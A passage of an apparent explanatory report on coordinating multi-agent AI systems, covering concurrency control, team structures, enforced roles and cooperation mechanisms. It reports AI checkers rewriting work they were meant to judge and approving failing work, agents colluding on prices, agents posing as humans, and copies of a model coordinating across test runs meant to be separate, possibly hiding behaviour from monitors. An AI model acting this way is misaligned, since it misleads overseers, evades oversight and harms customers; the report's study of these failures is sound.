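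On public sites, an agent can also avoid identification by posing as a person. To keep unidentified agents off DseWiki, its moderators would have had to make human editors prove that they were human. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes credentials that would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. Someone could still lend a credential to an agent.

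Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where AI systems could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting real people. By that standard, the helper that paid Lena's deposit needs one, and an agent that only looks up a hall's opening hours probably doesn't. The agents on DseWiki made no payments and wrote mainly to one another, so a rule limited to those two cases might not have covered them.

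## Rules and structures that keep agents from clashing

Identifiers help a victim find someone to hold responsible after agents cause damage. Other rules can prevent the damage, but each works only against certain kinds of failure. For example, a lock on a file stops two agents from overwriting each other's work, but it can't reconcile two departments that want different numbers of servers.

### A change that disappears

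Suppose the ticket company has 100 seats left for a concert. Agent A has just sold 3 by phone and agent B has sold 2 by email. Each reads the number of seats left, spends a minute on the paperwork and writes the new number.

| Second | Agent A | Agent B | Number on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 20 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 60 | Writes 97 | | 97 |
| 80 | | Writes 98 | 98 |

Only 95 seats are left, so the company can now sell three of them twice. Programmers call this a lost update. Xin Yang, Letian Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* that language models make lost updates more likely, because an agent may think for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it. Two ordinary programs that each take ten milliseconds would clash only if they started at almost the same moment.

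With a lock, only one agent at a time can use the number. B waits until A finishes at second 60, then reads 97 and writes 95 at second 120. The result is right, but B finishes 40 seconds later than it would have without the lock. The lock has to cover reading as well as writing, because if B had locked the file only while writing, it would still have written 98.

If A crashes while it holds the lock, B waits forever. A lease prevents this because it is a lock that expires after a set time. With a 90-second lease, B could start at second 90, having waited 70 seconds. A shorter lease would reduce that wait, but it might expire while its holder is still thinking, not crashed. If A is slow and writes 97 at second 160, after B has taken over and written 98, A's write erases B's. The system therefore also has to refuse writes from an agent whose lease has expired. *LeaseGuard* (2026) adds a check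 on whether the current holder is still healthy before another agent can take over.

A queue can avoid most of the waiting. The agents send the instructions "subtract 3" and "subtract 2" to a program that carries them out in order, rather than writing a new number themselves. Both agents can do their paperwork at the same time, and only the subtraction has to wait. This works because subtracting 2 is right whatever the number was before. When agents rewrite a web page, however, the new text depends on the old text they read, so they would have to queue for the whole job. If ten of them arrived together with a minute's work each, the last would wait nine minutes.

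### What it costs to prevent clashes

A system can also let every agent go ahead, then check for clashes at the end. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a design in which each file has a version number, and an agent must state which version it read when it tries to write. If the file has changed since, the system rejects the write and shows the agent the changes. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. In the ticket example, B would learn at second 80 that its number was out of date. No agent has to wait, but B may have to repeat a minute of thinking.

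Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured these costs on ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks they designed to clash, with ten trials of each. The table compares each method with running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Right result in only 13% of trials |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
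| Check at the end and start again | 0.93× | 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | Wrong result in about 5% of trials |

Locks saved almost no time because the agents read many things before they acted, so each soon held a lock on something the other needed. Starting again after such a deadlock was slower than taking turns.

In one pair, agent A had to repair three services that were running a faulty software version, and agent B had to set up a test copy of one of them. B read the faulty version at 4.5 seconds and created its copy at 6.1, and A repaired the original at 8.2. Both reported success, but the copy still had the fault. A rule against editing each other's work wouldn't have helped, because the agents had changed different things.

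CoAgent, the researchers' own system, notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and leaves the agent to judge whether the change matters. B corrected one setting and kept the rest of its work. The two agents finished in 32.8 seconds, versus 53.1 with locks and 63.7 when B had to start again. In the 5% of trials that went wrong, an agent received the notice and misjudged it. The system also has to be able to undo every action, so an agent must wait for the agents ahead of it to finish before sending an email or making a payment.

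Teams of programming agents often avoid locks by giving each agent its own copy of the code. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares this with a shared workspace in which a manager agent tells the others to keep out of each other's files. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, teams scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% with instructions alone, while a single agent scored 57.2%. The separate copies must still be combined, and many pairs of agents in CooperBench failed at that step.

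Agents can also claim a file before they edit it. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports no contradictory edits in its main runs with this method, compared with 5% to 10% in an earlier system that let several agents edit the same file at once. The claims are advisory, so one agent that ignores them can cause contradictory edits again.

### Coordinators, peers and single agents

Even when agents can share files safely, someone has to decide how to divide the work, or whether to divide it at all. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

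- independent agents, whose answers are simply joined together
- agents under a coordinator
- peers who debate
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some messages between peers

They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same total thinking budget. The table shows average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

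| Task | One agent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, a coordinator lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse than a single agent.

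Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Minecraft suits a team less well because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Their messages used up tokens they needed for the task.

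Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, since agents working as peers did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical model behind the rule picked the best arrangement in 87% of unseen cases, but it predicted success rates less well, explaining only a little over a third of their variation.

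The study is also known for its error factors, which estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. This order makes sense because nobody compares the answers of independent agents, while peers challenge each other and a coordinator can catch a mistake before passing it on. The factors don't measure how often agents failed. Independent agents failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor on its own didn't significantly predict success.

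Later studies mostly agree that whether teams help depends on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes that teams tend to help on work that divides easily and hurt on work with tightly connected steps. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. Given the same amount of thinking, the single agent did at least as well, except when it had trouble using a long context. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examines problems that each model could handle alone and finds that no single number describes the loss from working together.

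Newer models may benefit more from having a leader. In CooperBench's tests of GPT-5.5, a team with a leader programmed somewhat better than a single agent, whereas the older models in Kim and colleagues' study did slightly worse in teams. The coordinator in *Worse Together* did all the work itself, so its success is evidence for using one agent rather than for putting a manager in charge of several.

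### Roles that the software enforces

A team may include a checker so that no agent approves its own work. Most systems set this role only in the prompt, and nothing stops the checker from rewriting the work it is supposed to judge. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcing roles through permissions helps. Its planner can read the full requirements but can't change any code. The executor can change the code but sees only a short summary of the requirements. The checker can read the requirements and the executor's results, and gives the verdict.

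Across 400 valid runs with models from three companies, enforcing the agents' roles with permissions, rather than relying on instructions alone, made no clear difference to the pass rate, but it did change what the agents did. Checkers tried to edit the code 256 times when they had only instructions, and 72 times when permissions blocked them. A company that looked only at pass rates would miss this difference. It matters because if a checker has rewritten the code, nobody independent has approved it, and an investigator will find it harder to tell who made a mistake that got through.

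Permissions can't ensure that a checker reviews work carefully. When checkers gave a verdict on work that failed the tests, they approved it 49.4% of the time. That figure falls to 22.3% if the many runs without a verdict are counted as not approved. Checkers rejected good work less than 19% of the time. Some approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim to have finished.

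In one experiment, removing the checker raised the average score by 5.5 points. This is weak evidence against checking in general, because the experiment used only Gemini 3 Flash, which approved 77% of failing work in the other tests, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A checker that runs the tests itself might do better still.

TeamBench also found that teams helped most where a single agent did badly. On the fifth of tasks with the lowest single-agent scores, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent, while on the easiest three fifths it scored 7 to 10 points lower. Chance probably exaggerates this pattern. The study sorted tasks by the same single-agent scores it compared with the team's, so a single agent's bad luck on a task would inflate the team's advantage there.

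People aren't necessarily better checkers. In a small study with the same roles, people who worked with two agents typically spent three minutes on a task and took two actions, and 16 of the 17 approved the work. All-human teams typically spent 26 minutes.

### Making cooperation worthwhile

Locks and roles assume that the agents want the same result, or at least have a common boss. In the ticket company's dispute over servers, each agent did better by resetting the number, whatever the other did, although both would have gained if they had both accepted six. Solving this problem requires changing what the agents can expect from resetting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of doing this.

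**Repetition** means that the same agents meet again and remember what happened. In the server dispute, two agents that both accept six get 3 each per round. Over an expected five rounds, each gets 15. An agent that resets in the first round gets 4, but if the other agent then resets every time, the first gets 1 in each of the remaining four rounds, for a total of 8.

**Reputation.** Agents meet a different partner each time but can see how that partner behaved before. If an agent resets, others may later refuse to cooperate with it.

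**Mediation.** Each agent can let a third party, the mediator, choose for it under rules that everyone knows in advance. The mediator might accept six if both agents hand over the decision. If only one does, the mediator might reset for that agent. Handing over the decision is then safe, because the other agent can't take advantage of it.

In a **contract**, the agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose an agent that resets while the other accepts must pay 2 to the other agent. If B accepts, A now gets 3 by accepting and 2 by resetting. If B resets, A gets 2 by accepting and 1 by resetting. A therefore does better by accepting, whatever B does.

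Tewolde and colleagues proved that each method can make cooperation an equilibrium, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. But an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates remains possible, so the theory can't predict what agents will do. The experiments covered four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and one in which players contribute to a common fund. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, and each was prompted to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everybody does.

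| Method | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without any of the methods, this switching drove out the few cooperative agents. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the agents that cooperated too little, because cooperating had become in each agent's own interest. The simulation only changed the mix of six existing models, so it can't show what would happen if developers trained new ones to exploit the rules.

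Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, and giving them more history made things worse. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which people tended to give more in indirect exchanges than in repeated exchanges with the same partner. But that experiment tested whether people who had received help passed it on to others, not whether a good record earned them help.

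The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The overall average was 0.80, but one version of Gemini averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged only 0.56. A contract moves points between agents, so a generous agent can agree to give away its share.

The games were also built on the assumption that contracts would be enforced. A company can enforce a contract between its own agents, and a booking exchange can enforce one between its members, but on the open internet there may be nobody to collect the payment.

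### When agents cooperate too well

Anything that helps agents cooperate can also help them cooperate against someone else, as Tewolde and colleagues themselves warn. If the two agents in the server dispute belonged to rival ticket sellers, a contract that fined whoever cut prices would work just as well, and customers would pay higher prices.

Anderson argues that developers face the same problem when they train agents, because reducing miscoordination, conflict or collusion can make one of the others worse. Training agents to work as helpers for a lead agent makes them defer to others, so they may go along with a group that is doing something it shouldn't. Training them in competition may make them harder to exploit, but also more ruthless. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team gives it a reason to exaggerate that contribution or hide its methods from the others. Adding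 another model to catch such behaviour may not help, since agents that still benefit from it have a reason to learn to hide it.

The Hugging Face attack and the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena fit this argument well, since the developers partly blamed such training for their agents' behavior. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in the fight over the backend, but it also cooperated when it shouldn't have. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found copies of it coordinating through public code repositories across test runs that were meant to be separate. This doesn't show that the same training caused both the truces and the coordination. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains helpers much as OpenAI does, but treats this as unconfirmed.

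Other results suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed. Mythos 5 was also the best of Anthropic's models at seeing through a lying scout and at listening to a group member with a decisive fact. It could hardly have improved at both if becoming more trusting always meant becoming less suspicious. An agent that can tell when to defer doesn't have to treat every case the same way.

Anthropic's pricing experiment is harder to fit into the argument. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Agents without a private channel still matched prices on a public board.

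These agents weren't deferring to anyone, but selfish sellers might still have a reason to keep prices up. Suppose four sellers buy tickets at €10 and sell them at €20 to 100 customers, who always choose the cheapest. Each sells 25 tickets and earns €250 a round. A seller that cuts its price to €19 gets all 100 customers and earns €900 that round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to €10, it earns nothing from then on. It would have earned €1,000 from four rounds at €20. Repetition works in CoopEval for the same reason, and a public price list gives each seller the record it needs to respond to a price cut.

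Matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't report how far above wholesale the agents' prices stayed when they couldn't message each other. Still, training agents to be less deferential wouldn't prevent this kind of collusion, and neither would reading their messages, because they may collude without sending any.

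Anderson's argument applies less to rules outside the model. A lock can protect the seat count without making the agents more agreeable, and permissions can keep a checker from rewriting code even if it tries to. A company can also let its agents discuss who is editing which file while keeping them off any channel shared with a competitor's agents. Prices are harder to hide because customers need to see them. A website can't hide its price list from sellers' agents without also hiding it from customers' agents, unless it can tell them apart.
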